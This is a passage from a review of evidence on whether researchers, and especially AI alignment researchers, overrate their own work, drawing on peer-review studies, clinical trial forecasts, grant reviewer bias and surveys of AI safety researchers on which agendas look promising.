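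Authors also did better than reviewers at predicting which papers other researchers would cite. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) followed the papers of 797 of these authors for 16 months. The papers that authors ranked highest received 20 citations on average, twice as many as those they ranked lowest. Among accepted papers, the difference in citations between authors' papers with the highest and lowest review scores was smaller and not statistically significant. The most cited paper, with 979 citations, was one that its authors had ranked first and reviewers had given only 5 out of 10.

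A few very successful papers account for much of this gap. Among accepted papers, those ranked highest had a median of 8 citations and those ranked lowest had 6. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had at least one author who ranked them first, but 5 had at least one who ranked them last. Authors might also work harder to promote their favourites. The gap remained when Su and colleagues left out self-citations, though other kinds of promotion could still contribute to it.

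ICML uses the rankings to adjust review scores with a method called the Isotonic Mechanism, which finds the set of scores closest to the reviewers' that doesn't contradict the author's ranking. If reviewers give an author's four papers 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author thinks the third paper is better than the second, the adjusted scores are 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. To test the method, Su, Zhang and colleagues picked one reviewer's score for each paper at random, adjusted it, and compared the result with the average of the paper's other scores. The adjustment reduced the squared error by 19% to 23%, depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings.

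Some of this improvement would occur even if authors knew nothing about their papers' quality. If two papers are equally good, a ranking made by flipping a coin will contradict the reviewers half the time. When it does, averaging the two scores halves their squared error, so the overall reduction is 25%. The measured reduction would be about 17% if the comparison were with two other reviewers, whose scores also contain errors. Coin flips would do worse on real papers, which differ in quality. Still, the acceptance and citation results are better evidence than this improvement that authors know something about their papers' quality.

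ICML repeated the exercise in 2024 and 2025, then gave the rankings a limited role in its 2026 reviews. Su and Su explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the conference flags papers whose authors strongly disagree with the reviewers, so that the people overseeing the reviews can check them or find another reviewer. The flag doesn't reveal whether the authors think the score is too high or too low. In *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2026) propose also using rankings to help choose prizewinners.

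Rastogi and colleagues object that rankings can't be a gold standard if co-authors disagree about a third of the time, but the ICML results suggest that rankings can still be useful. A more serious problem may be that the authors knew their rankings wouldn't affect any decision. If rankings did affect decisions, a professor might move a student's paper up to help the student find a job. Only 59% of the authors said that they would probably give the same ranking if the conference used it to make decisions.

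### Doctors forecasting their own trials

A clinical trial's leaders usually have to register the main outcome they will measure and the planned completion date in advance, which makes their optimism easier to check. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) invited the leaders of 4,443 newly registered trials to forecast how their own trial would turn out, and 740 did so. Each leader judged a single trial in absolute terms rather than comparing it with others.

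| Outcome | Trials with a known result | Average forecast | How often it happened | Ability to tell trials apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistically significant benefit on the main measure | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.76 |
| Recruiting the planned number of patients | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.64 |
| Finishing by the planned date | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.55 |

The last column is the chance that a trial that succeeded had a higher forecast than one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The investigators were most realistic about the scientific result and best at predicting it. They were far too optimistic about the schedule, as one would expect from the planning fallacy, and could hardly tell which trials would finish on time.

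The investigators' Brier score was 0.25 for predicting the scientific result, the same as for always answering 50%, and 0.52 for predicting whether the trial would finish on time. About 27% of similar trials finish on time, and giving that figure for every trial would have scored 0.14. Some investigators may have felt that they ought to sound confident about their own trial, and because the response rate was low, those who answered may not be typical.

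None of this shows that the investigators were more optimistic than outsiders would have been. Benjamin and colleagues mention an earlier study of neurology trials that did compare the two groups and found that experts working on a trial were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts. If alignment were similar, specialists could greatly overestimate their agenda's chances and still have an own-agenda premium of zero, because outsiders would overestimate those chances just as much. This is only one study in another field, but it is a good reason not to attribute every inflated forecast to partiality.

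People who run trials seem to think that others are more optimistic than they are. In the interview study *Projection of participant recruitment to primary care research*, everyone interviewed thought that investigators generally overestimate how many patients they will recruit, but several said they tried to be as pessimistic as possible about their own studies. One investigator explained the overestimates with the example of a family doctor interested in back pain, who might see two or three such patients a week and assume that each of his partners does too, when in fact their patients are coming to him. An alignment researcher who made this mistake would assume that other agendas were doing as well as her own, and could overrate them.

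### Good conduct and credit for joint work

One survey asked scientists to compare their own field with others, though on conduct rather than progress. For *Bounded research ethicality*, Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024) invited every doctoral student and every researcher with a doctorate employed at a state-funded Swedish university, and 11,050 replied. Respondents read eight rules of good research practice, such as being open about methods and commercial interests. They then compared themselves with colleagues in their field, and their field with other fields.

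| | Better | The same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself, compared with others in the field | 44% | 55% | Under 1% |
| One's field, compared with other fields | 29% | 63% | 8% |

The first answer could be accurate for most respondents, because if a few researchers behave very badly, nearly everyone else really is better than average. The second answer is harder to defend. In each of the 38 subfields where Lindkvist and colleagues had at least 30 respondents, respondents on average rated their own field's conduct above that of other fields. These ratings can't all be right, although in 16 of the subfields the preference was too weak to distinguish from chance.

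On the seven-point scale, researchers rated themselves 0.65 points above the midpoint and their field 0.31 points above it. The correlation between the two ratings was only 0.14, so researchers who rated themselves above their colleagues were not much more likely to rate their field above others. If the same holds for alignment, a founder who sees an agenda as her own achievement might overrate it more than an employee who sees it as his field.

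The numbers probably overstate how biased these researchers were. The scale ran from "much less" to "much more than other researchers", and people who behave well may tick "more" just to say so, without comparing themselves with others. Most researchers probably also find most of the rules easy to follow, and people tend to think they are better than others at easy things. Alignment research is hard, so specialists might not favour their own field in the same way when judging its progress.

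Scientists also tend to overestimate their share of joint work. Herz, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Authors overestimate their contribution to scientific work, demonstrating a strong bias*, found that most authors do this, whatever their position in the author list. Donner and Vincent-Lamarre (2025), in *Almost Always Unequal*, analysed 46,910 claims by applicants for Canadian scholarships and fellowships, who had to state what percentage of the work on each of their papers they had done. On papers with two authors, first authors claimed an average of 79% and second authors 49%, which adds up to 128%. On papers with three authors, the averages were 77%, 41% and 37%, or 155% in total.

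Those totals combine claims about different papers, because the applicants' co-authors gave no estimates. They could exceed 100% without anyone overclaiming if ambitious young researchers do more than most people in the same position on the author list. The applicants also wanted money, though they didn't know whether the selection committees would use the percentages. Neither problem applies to a study of 699 business students, in which everyone in a group judged the same work. PsyPost reports that the claims within groups of eight or more added up to over 140%.

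Estimating a percentage share means comparing one's own work with everyone else's, so it resembles the judgement that specialists make about their agenda. An obvious explanation for the inflated shares is that people remember their own work better than their co-authors'. Co-authors' shares can be checked because they should add up to 100%, but there is no such total for checking two alignment groups that both say they have made a lot of progress.

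### From papers to agendas

A research agenda is larger than a paper or a trial and usually smaller than a field. Studies of papers, trials and fields each test a different part of the claim that alignment researchers may overrate progress in their own agendas.

| Judgement | Kind | About | What researchers could check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will my paper get in? | Absolute | A project | The conference's decision |
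| Which of my papers is best? | Comparative, but only among one's own | A project | Decisions, review scores and citations |
| Will my trial succeed? | Absolute | A project | Trial results and the public register |
| Do I behave better than my colleagues? | Comparative | A person | Only other people's answers |
| Does my field behave better than others? | Comparative | A field | Only other fields' answers |
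| How much of this paper is my work? | Comparative | A person | A total of 100% |

None of these studies had scientists compare the progress of their own work with a rival's and later checked who was right. The closest are the Swedish survey, which compares fields, and the conference and trial studies, which concern whether research succeeds.

The success of authors' rankings might suggest that specialists could rank alignment agendas too. But when a researcher compares two of her own papers, her generosity and her premium for her own work raise both ratings equally, so they cancel out:

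own paper 1 − own paper 2 = difference in perceived merit

When she compares her agenda with someone else's, only the generosity cancels out:

own agenda − other agenda = difference in perceived merit + premium

Even the first equation holds only if she is equally fond of all her papers, and she may not be if she was the lead author of only one. A funder can still reasonably ask an interpretability group which of its five projects deserves more money. The ICML results give some reason to trust the answer, provided that the group has nothing to gain by slanting it, but no reason to trust the group's judgment on whether interpretability deserves more money than AI control.

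The size of the errors doesn't carry over to research agendas either. The gap between 70% and 26% depends on how many papers NeurIPS accepts, and an agenda has no comparable figure. Acceptance rates and citations would be poor substitutes. A conference can accept good papers from an agenda that will never make AI safer, and an agenda with 200 researchers will collect more citations than one with 10, mostly from its own members.

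Overrating is probably harder to correct when a research agenda never receives a clear verdict. Machine learning researchers regularly submit papers and learn the results within months, yet they still greatly overestimated their chances of acceptance, even though they had just read the usual acceptance rate. A researcher who has worked on agent foundations for ten years may never have received a clear rejection of the whole approach. Recording yearly targets, as suggested earlier, would do for an alignment group what the public register does for trials. It wouldn't settle whether the agenda will eventually work, but it would commit the group's specialists to specific expectations that could prove wrong.

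## How grant reviewers rate work close to their own

Grant reviewers score other scientists' proposals, both inside and outside their own area, and those scores help decide who gets funded. When someone asks alignment specialists how their agenda compares with others, their task is more like grant review than like authors ranking their own papers, because those authors don't have to compare their papers with anyone else's.

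The evidence on whether grant reviewers favour their own area is mixed. At the world's largest funder of biomedical research, applicants did better when influential reviewers had used their work. But in a randomised experiment at a medical school, reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise.

### Separating favour from knowledge

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards most of its grants on the advice of committees of working scientists. The economist Danielle Li studied these committees, first in a draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), and then in a published paper. The draft quotes a reviewer who specialised in neurotoxicology: "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science". Such a reviewer may be unfair to applicants in other fields, but presumably can also tell good neurotoxicology from bad. Li wanted to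 measure both the bias and the expertise.

She linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that had judged them. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the five years before the meeting. Good scientists get more citations, so just comparing applicants who had many close reviewers with applicants who had few would have been misleading.

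Li addressed this by using the difference between permanent and temporary members of NIH committees. Permanent members serve four-year terms, and temporary members come in as needed. Both have similar scientific records, but permanent members have more influence. Suppose two permanent members have cited applicant A and two temporary members have cited applicant B. The applicants are probably about equally good, so if A does better, it is presumably because the members who know A's work have more influence.

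Li also needed to know how good the applications were, including the ones the NIH rejected. Scientists often apply for these grants with nearly finished work, and publish it even if they don't get the money. So she looked for papers by each applicant that matched the application's title and came out too soon for a grant to have affected them. She then counted how often those papers were cited.

Researchers who have a measure of application quality can distinguish reviewers' liking for their own area from their knowledge of it. Reviewers who only like their area will raise the chances of every application in it, while those who know it well will raise the chances of the good applications and lower those of the bad ones.

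Li found both. In the draft, each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, so a 20% chance would become about 20.6%. That increase was as large as the one from improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation.

Committees were also better at judging applicants whose work their permanent members knew. The draft estimated that the correlation between quality and funding was over 50% higher for these applicants. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) reports that a 2015 version lowered the figure to 30%.

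The improvement came from identifying strong applications. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) point out in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* that close reviewers did not make committees better at identifying weak ones. We would expect this if close reviewers both favour work like their own and know more about it. Favour and knowledge would both help a strong application, but favour would help a weak one while knowledge would hurt it.

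Overall, close reviewers' knowledge helped funding decisions slightly more than their favouritism hurt them. If the NIH had excluded these reviewers, the average quality of funded projects would have fallen by around 3%, according to *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), a summary by the journal's publisher, the American Economic Association. In the paper itself, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

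Citation counts may make the close reviewers look slightly more accurate than they are. Reviewers who have cited an applicant before may well do so again, so some of their apparent foresight could come from knowing what they and their colleagues like to read. This would be a bigger problem in alignment, where a handful of reviewers could supply a good share of a paper's citations.

### Harsher on nearby proposals

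*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment run inside a real grant competition at a US medical school. The competition drew 150 short, single-author proposals for research on endocrine diseases. The researchers recruited 142 accomplished medical scientists to review them. Some had published on these diseases, some had only coauthored papers with people who had, and some had no connection to the subject.

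Each reviewer scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, which produced 2,130 scores. Reviewers worked alone and didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them. To measure closeness, Boudreau and colleagues compared the subject keywords of each proposal with those of the reviewer's papers.

Their main calculation is very similar to the one for the own-agenda premium:

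score = proposal's merit + reviewer's generosity + β × distance

Distance runs from near 0 for the closest pairs of reviewer and proposal to 1 for the most distant. β was +0.86, so the closest reviewers scored a proposal almost a point lower than the most distant ones would have. In the report's terms, this is a negative premium for work in their own area. The estimate is imprecise, but its 95% range, roughly 0.2 to 1.5, is entirely above zero.

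Boudreau and colleagues think reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work because they noticed more flaws in them. Applicants describe the merits of their proposals, so anyone can see them, but it may take a specialist to notice that the method won't work. If reviewers had been marking down competitors, we would expect them to be especially harsh on the very closest proposals, but scores fell steadily with closeness. Junior and senior reviewers also behaved alike.

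Gallo and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary grant reviews, where reviewers knew who had applied. They analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications from 2009 to 2012. Two reviewers scored each application without discussing it and rated their own expertise in its subject. Reviewers who rated themselves more expert gave harsher scores, with a difference of 0.84 points on a five-point scale between the lowest and highest levels of expertise.

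Tichy found the opposite in the technology forecasts, where people who claimed to know more were more optimistic. His experts were judging whole technologies, while these reviewers were reading 15 to 20 pages of a specific plan, which gave them much more to find fault with.

The result from Gallo and colleagues is weaker evidence than the experiment. Self-rated expertise explained less than 3% of the variation in scores, and reviewers were not assigned at random. Most reviewers also judged only one application, so we can't adjust for how generous each one generally is. Reviewers who score harshly might also tend to rate their own expertise highly.

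### Why the results differ

The three studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Li | Boudreau and colleagues | Gallo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a reviewer close | Has cited the applicant | Writes about similar subjects | Claims expertise in the subject |
| Reviewers know who applied | Yes | No | Yes |
| How they score | After a committee discussion | Alone | Alone |
| Money involved | $1.7 million for an average grant | $2,500 prizes, then a chance at seed grants | $1.4 million for a median application |
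| How closer work fares | Better | Worse | Worse |

The amount of money at stake doesn't seem to explain whether reviewers favour their own area. The medical school's prizes were small, but the applications that Gallo and colleagues studied asked for almost as much as an NIH grant, and reviewers were still harsher on work they knew well. A reviewer's influence over time may matter more. A permanent NIH member helps to shape a field for four years, whereas Gallo's reviewers typically read one application for a very small fee and had little chance to steer money towards their own area.

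A committee member who knows an applicant's work may also persuade the others by speaking up for it in the discussion. The NIH destroys individual scores after the meeting, so Li could not check whether the close reviewers themselves gave higher scores.

Discussion doesn't always help an application. In an experiment by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, 247 medical faculty members reviewed research proposals. They seldom raised very low scores after learning what others thought, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* (2019). The most highly cited reviewers changed their scores 24% less often than the rest. If a specialist finds a serious flaw, an enthusiastic colleague may not be able to rescue the proposal.

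The way each study measures closeness probably explains more of the disagreement. People mostly cite work they find useful, so Li's close reviewers are likely to respect the applicant. Sharing keywords with an applicant doesn't imply respect. For example, an interpretability researcher who wants to reverse-engineer whole models would share most keywords with one who thinks this is hopeless and prefers lightweight tools, but each might reject the other's proposal.

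Favouring one's own school of thought, which the sociologists Travis and Collins called "cognitive cronyism" in 1991, is different from favouring one's own topic. Boudreau and colleagues mention cognitive cronyism as a reason to expect reviewers to give higher scores to work close to their own, but note that reviewers who want to protect an orthodox theory might mark down nearby work that conflicts with it. A keyword measure of closeness doesn't distinguish allies from opponents, so higher scores for allies and lower scores for opponents could partly cancel out.

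Reviewers sometimes favour their own field, and not only people they know or cite. In *Information Advantage or Bias Related to Social Ties*, Onishi and Owan studied Japanese research grants from 2005 to 2016 and found that reviewers gave higher scores to applicants in fields similar to their own, even after allowing for the applicant's characteristics and the proposal's quality.

The effect of expertise may also depend on whether reviewers know who the applicant is. A specialist reading an anonymous proposal mostly uses her extra knowledge to find problems with it, but if she knows who wrote it, she may also know that the applicant has made difficult experiments work before. This fits Gallo and colleagues' finding that, when the applicant was senior, an increase of one standard deviation in expertise made junior reviewers 0.24 points harsher but senior reviewers only 0.09 points harsher.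 Senior reviewers are more likely to know an applicant's record, and may forgive a weak methods section because of it.

No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. The NIH committees may be the better guide for alignment, since the field is small enough that reviewers could often guess who wrote an anonymous proposal. But an alignment funder who asks specialists for separate written opinions would be closer to the setup Gallo and colleagues studied.

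### Judging a proposal or an agenda

These reviewers were judging other people's proposals in related areas, not their own research agendas. A reviewer can be hard on the proposals in an area and still think highly of the area itself. A debate researcher, for example, may reject eight of ten debate proposals because she sees their flaws, and still believe that debate deserves more money than any other agenda. So the lower scores that reviewers in the medical school experiment gave to proposals close to their own work don't show that specialists underrate their own agenda.

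*The Quality of Expertise* also describes choice-driven overoptimism among experts. This bias should matter less when a reviewer rates an applicant's study, because she chose her area but not the study. The inflated forecasts that authors gave for their own papers are a better guide to how she would judge her own project.

Alignment agendas may also differ more from each other than the research areas in these studies do. Boudreau and colleagues compare their reviewers' range of expertise to the range within a single natural science, and warn against applying the result to very distant fields. A reviewer of endocrine research can probably follow most of a proposal on heart disease, but an interpretability researcher may not be able to follow a proof in agent foundations at all.

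### What a funder loses by excluding specialists

An alignment funder worried about favouritism could bar specialists from reviewing proposals on their own agenda. Li's model of grant review helps show when this would be a mistake. In her model, a committee relies on a reviewer who knows more about applications in her own area but also benefits personally when they are funded. The reviewer therefore recommends some applications that fall below the committee's standard.

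Suppose a funder receives ten debate proposals. Five are worth 80 points each, five are worth 40, and the money for each grant would buy 65 points elsewhere. An outsider can't tell the proposals apart, so he values each at the average of 60 and recommends none. A specialist can tell exactly which proposals are worth 80 and which are worth 40, but her scores may be biased.

| Who advises the funder | Proposals that score above 65 | Gain from following the advice |
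|---|---|---|
| Outsider | None | 0 |
| Specialist who adds 10 points | The five good ones | +75 |
| Specialist who adds 30 points | All ten | −50 |
| Specialist who takes off 20 points | None | 0 |

The specialist who adds 10 points is biased, but the funder should still listen to her, because 10 points isn't enough to lift the poor proposals above the funding threshold. The one who adds 30 points does harm if the funder trusts her scores. If the funder realises that she recommends everything, her advice becomes useless, since it no longer separates good proposals from bad. Similarly, in Li's model, once the reviewer's bias passes a certain level, the committee stops listening and funds nothing in the reviewer's area.

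The medical school experiment should make funders worry about the case in the last row. A specialist who notices more flaws can reject good proposals that a more lenient reviewer would have passed. If specialists review the debate proposals and outsiders review the control proposals, debate could lose funding because its reviewers understood it better. Funders can guard against this by giving every proposal the same mix of close and distant reviewers. Boudreau and colleagues also suggest adjusting scores statistically for each reviewer's generosity and distance from the proposal.

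In all three specialist rows, the good proposals still score 40 points higher than the poor ones. So, as with authors ranking their own papers, a funder could ask specialists which debate proposals are best, as long as none comes from a close collaborator. It could then ask a more mixed group how much money debate should get overall.

Reviewers who specialize in a proposal's topic can know things that other reviewers don't. Franzoni and colleagues studied 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, from 2012 to 2018. They used language models to measure how closely each proposal matched the reviewer's earlier publications, and followed the funded projects for at least five years. Specialists' scores predicted the projects' publications, citations and wider influence, while other reviewers' scores did not.

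Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence over funding decisions than other reviewers, but they were no better at predicting results. An alignment funder who replaces a debate specialist with a celebrated researcher from another agenda may therefore get a less informative opinion and find it more persuasive.

But the specialists also made larger errors on average when predicting how successful a project would be. Their low scores were generally accurate, but their high scores were often much too high. Some of this is unavoidable, because a project ranked at the very top can't do better than predicted. Franzoni and colleagues suggest that specialists may also exaggerate the importance of their own area or promote it on purpose, but they did not test these explanations. They also had to correct statistically for rejected proposals, which have no results to check.

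This helps reconcile the conflicting studies, because specialists could be harsher than outsiders on most proposals in their area and still be far too enthusiastic about the few they love. If alignment is similar, a funder should take it seriously when a control specialist calls a control proposal hopeless, and be more careful when she calls one a breakthrough.

An alignment funder would also struggle to exclude everyone with a connection to an applicant. Li counted a single citation in five years as closeness, and in a small agenda everyone who understands the proposal might meet that standard. Even the NIH faces complaints about losing expertise. 27 UNIHTED's *The Quiet Attack On Science*, from a campaign against recent changes to the agency's peer review, lists "minimizing scientific expertise" among those made since January 2025.

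The NIH estimate also leaves out the possibility that keeping biased reviewers deters applications from people who expect unfair treatment. Li measured how well committees chose among the applications they received. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li points out that a researcher who expects bias against her field may put less effort into her research. The American Economic Association reports her similar concern about students who stay out of a field because it looks like a club. If students thought every adviser to alignment funders favoured interpretability, fewer might try agent foundations, and funders might receive fewer proposals for such work.

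## What surveys of AI safety researchers show

Studies of grant reviewers, authors and trial leaders apply to alignment only by analogy. It is better to ask alignment researchers themselves, as several groups have done since 2023. But nobody seems to have published a proper comparison of how specialists and outsiders rate the same agendas. Most of these groups also asked how promising or important a line of work is, rather than how much progress it has made. The answers can differ, since a researcher might want more money for her agenda because she thinks it has achieved very little.

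### Ratings from people who know the area

The most detailed ranking is in *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The report divides technical research on making AI reliable and secure into 105 areas, grouped into 20 categories. Its team invited 515 researchers, mostly people who had written the papers chosen as examples of each area, and 53 took part.

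Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them. They marked, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with two statements about each area. The first was that solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (importance). The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances (tractability). O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. Here are some of the results, with the number of raters in brackets:

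| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 | 1 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 | 13 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 | 15 |
| Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 | 32 |
| Embedded agency (a topic in agent foundations) | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 10.96 | 59 |
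| Feature and circuit analysis (a kind of interpretability) | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 | 60 |

Control ranks above debate, but there may be no one who rated both. Four people rated control and ten rated debate.

O'Brien and colleagues realised that respondents might favour their own areas. They say they couldn't check because the survey was anonymous, but they hoped to make the bias more uniform by having everyone rate areas they knew. This would work if every area got the same boost, because the order would then stay the same. By the rating formula given earlier, an area's average is:

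average rating = perceived merit + average premium + average generosity of its raters

The ranking reflects merit only if the last two terms are the same for every area. The premium probably differs, because each area is rated by a mix of people who work on it and people who work on something related. For example, an interpretability researcher who studies circuits would also have seen questions about other kinds of interpretability. An area rated mostly by its own specialists would get a larger premium than one rated mostly by researchers from related areas.

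Differences in how generously people rate are an even bigger problem with so few raters. If generosity varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the average of three ratings will typically be off by about 0.35 points, and the gap between two such averages by about 0.5. The importance scores of the top fifteen areas all lie between 4 and 5, so chance differences in who answered could easily reorder them, regardless of merit.

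The respondents made 546 assessments, or about five per area. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question, including every area under fairness, ethics and privacy. Half of the remaining 76 had six raters or fewer for importance, and 29 of those had only three or four. If one of the three people who gave the top area a 5 for importance had given it a 3, the area would have fallen to sixth place. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as directional.

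O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether respondents favoured their own research areas, because the survey asked about expertise only in broad terms such as "machine learning" or "public policy". Respondents could have named their specific areas and stayed anonymous. O'Brien and colleagues suggest asking for specific areas next time, which would help only if people also rated areas they don't work on, so that specialists' ratings could be compared with outsiders'.

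Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area a 4 or higher on both questions, but this isn't strong evidence of optimism because each respondent made about ten assessments on average. If someone has a 30% chance of finding any given area promising and judges ten areas independently, the chance that they find at least one promising is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Even among fairly sceptical researchers, nearly all would therefore find at least one promising area, particularly as they were choosing from their own fields.

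Everyone who rated feature and circuit analysis had chosen interpretability as a field they knew, so its low score is evidence that researchers don't favour everything in the fields they know. Their importance ratings had a variance of 2.95, or a standard deviation of 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, so some must have thought it vital and others nearly worthless. It would be useful to know whether those who rated it highly were the ones who worked on it.

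### Predicting what colleagues think

In early 2024, AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. According to its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, respondents first rated how promising they found various kinds of alignment research, from "very unpromising" to "very promising", and then predicted how the community as a whole would answer.

The researchers surveyed most favoured evaluations (tests of what models can and will do) and interpretability, followed by methods for controlling a model's behaviour, attempts to have AI solve alignment, and finally theoretical work. Their average predictions of their colleagues' ratings closely matched the actual ratings. This is better than one might have expected, since the economists surveyed by Andre and Falk badly misjudged what their colleagues wanted.

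The match between the average predictions and the average ratings counts only weakly against the idea that specialists are blind to other agendas. Someone can know from job adverts and lunchtime conversation that interpretability is popular without knowing what it achieved last year. The averages could also match even if respondents knew nothing about each other's views. Suppose 60 out of 100 respondents rate interpretability +2 and theory 0, and the other 40 do the reverse. Interpretability then averages +1.2 and theory +0.8. If everyone assumes that the whole community agrees with them, the predictions also average +1.2 and +0.8, even though every individual prediction is wrong.

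Respondents didn't always project their own opinions in this way. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years, but they predicted that most of their colleagues did. Measuring how well they knew the field's views on research would require comparing each person's prediction with the community's average.

Respondents generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI, and that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. A researcher can hold both doubts and still overrate her own agenda, because if she thinks it is the only one making progress, she will also think the field is in trouble.

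Another of AE Studio's findings fits the claim slightly better. Respondents were more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they predicted their colleagues would be. Researchers who know their own gains better than other people's would show this gap if their hopes rest partly on their own work. But the gap could also arise because pessimists write more blog posts, which would make the field seem more pessimistic than it is.

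AE Studio suspects that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is more tangible, measurable and prestigious. This explanation is close to the worry about steady visible gains, but nobody asked respondents for their reasons. AE Studio also has an interest in the answer because it pursues neglected approaches, and it concludes from the survey that the field needs more of them. It thinks most of these approaches would count as theoretical work, which respondents liked least.

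The ranking also depends on who took part. If specialists rate their own agenda higher by some premium, its average rises by:

increase = premium × share of respondents who work on it

If respondents add 1.5 points when rating their own agenda, an agenda that 30% of them work on gains 0.45 points in the average rating, while one that 2% work on gains only 0.03. Large agendas can therefore look more promising just because they are large. The ranking would also be easy to predict, since most people in a small field know where everyone works.

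AE Studio recruited respondents through posts on two discussion sites. Its *Survey for alignment researchers!* encouraged anyone associated with alignment to take part, in return for a $40 donation to charity. One reader who had quit the survey halfway suspected that the respondents were mostly junior and not very involved. AE Studio replied that about 80% had funding for their alignment work and 75% had been doing it for more than a year. The order of preferences doesn't seem peculiar to this sample, because MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, reported a similar order among its applicants and mentors for summer 2024.

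A respondent could also call every kind of research promising without giving anything up. The categories were broad, so a control researcher who called "controlling the AI" promising might have been thinking of her own agenda or of half a dozen others in the same category.

AE Studio has published the anonymised answers and its code as the *alignment survey dashboard*, so anyone can filter the results, but nobody seems to have published a comparison by respondents' area of research. Respondents' employers would be a poor guide to their agendas, because someone at Redwood Research probably works on control, but someone at OpenAI or Anthropic could work on almost anything.

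### Naming the best direction

*Big Picture AI Safety* is based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them which research direction or other activity would reduce existential risk the most. People find it harder to praise everything when they have to name the best. The experts were to answer from their own view of the world, without deferring to others.

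Six of the researchers favoured mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, and two spoke against it. Four favoured testing models from the outside and four favoured governance. Some named research in their own area. Gillian Hadfield wanted research on whether AI systems can learn a society's rules by observing it, and was already running experiments on that question. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped develop AI control, wanted better ways to check whether AI systems could get around control measures.

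Others didn't fit the pattern. Greenblatt also thought testing from the outside deserved more effort relative to interpretability than it was getting. Nanda, who works on interpretability, put it in the "big if true" category, while Evan Hubinger, better known for research on deceptive AI, found it hard to imagine succeeding without interpretability.

One interviewee, Holly Elmore, accused people in AI safety of persuading themselves that the work they enjoyed was the best way to save the world. But Elmore campaigns for a pause in AI development and recommended public outreach, so the same suspicion could apply to her.

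Neither her remark nor the interviews can show that anyone was biased. People usually choose the work they think matters most, so even unbiased researchers would usually name their own work as the most important. The interviews also covered only 17 people, chosen partly for diversity of opinion and partly because they were easy to reach, and the interviewer didn't word the question the same way for everyone.

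### Where the next dollar should go

In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk, attendees including leaders of AI safety organisations answered a survey about priorities, and 59 allowed the organisers to publish their answers. When asked to pick up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical AI safety research. It ranked tenth out of 14, well behind advocacy and policy work.

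The other 85% may still have thought technical research was going well but already had enough money, or that policy work was more neglected. Technical research was also a single option on the list, so the answers don't separate interpretability from control or debate.

In another question, attendees rated whether the community should direct fewer or more resources to various risks "on the current margin", on a scale from −2 to +2. The risk of people using AI to seize power averaged +0.78. The risk of misaligned AI taking over averaged −0.14, which surprised the organisers. A critic replied that this result was unsurprising because respondents had probably read the question in two ways. Some may have wanted more resources overall and voted for more of everything. Others may have assumed a fixed total and so had to mark some risks down to mark others up.

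Two respondents could both think that misaligned AI is the most important risk and still give it opposite scores. The first wants the community to grow and answers +1 for every risk. The second assumes total funding is fixed, thinks misaligned AI already gets most of it, and answers −1 for misaligned AI and +1 for everything else. Their scores for misaligned AI average to zero, although neither thinks it unimportant. Counting the respondents who gave no negative answers would provide a rough check, since they can't have been moving money from one risk to another.

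A later survey came closer to comparing specialists with outsiders. In 2026 Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, put 14 statements to a panel of 14 researchers, most of whom focused on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale). CaML then put the same statements, and one more, to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. Both groups rated their agreement from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree).

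| Statement | Panel | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| At the margin, s-risk work in AI is more important than work on existential risk | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| S-risk research is making good progress and is on track | Disagreed | −2.0 |

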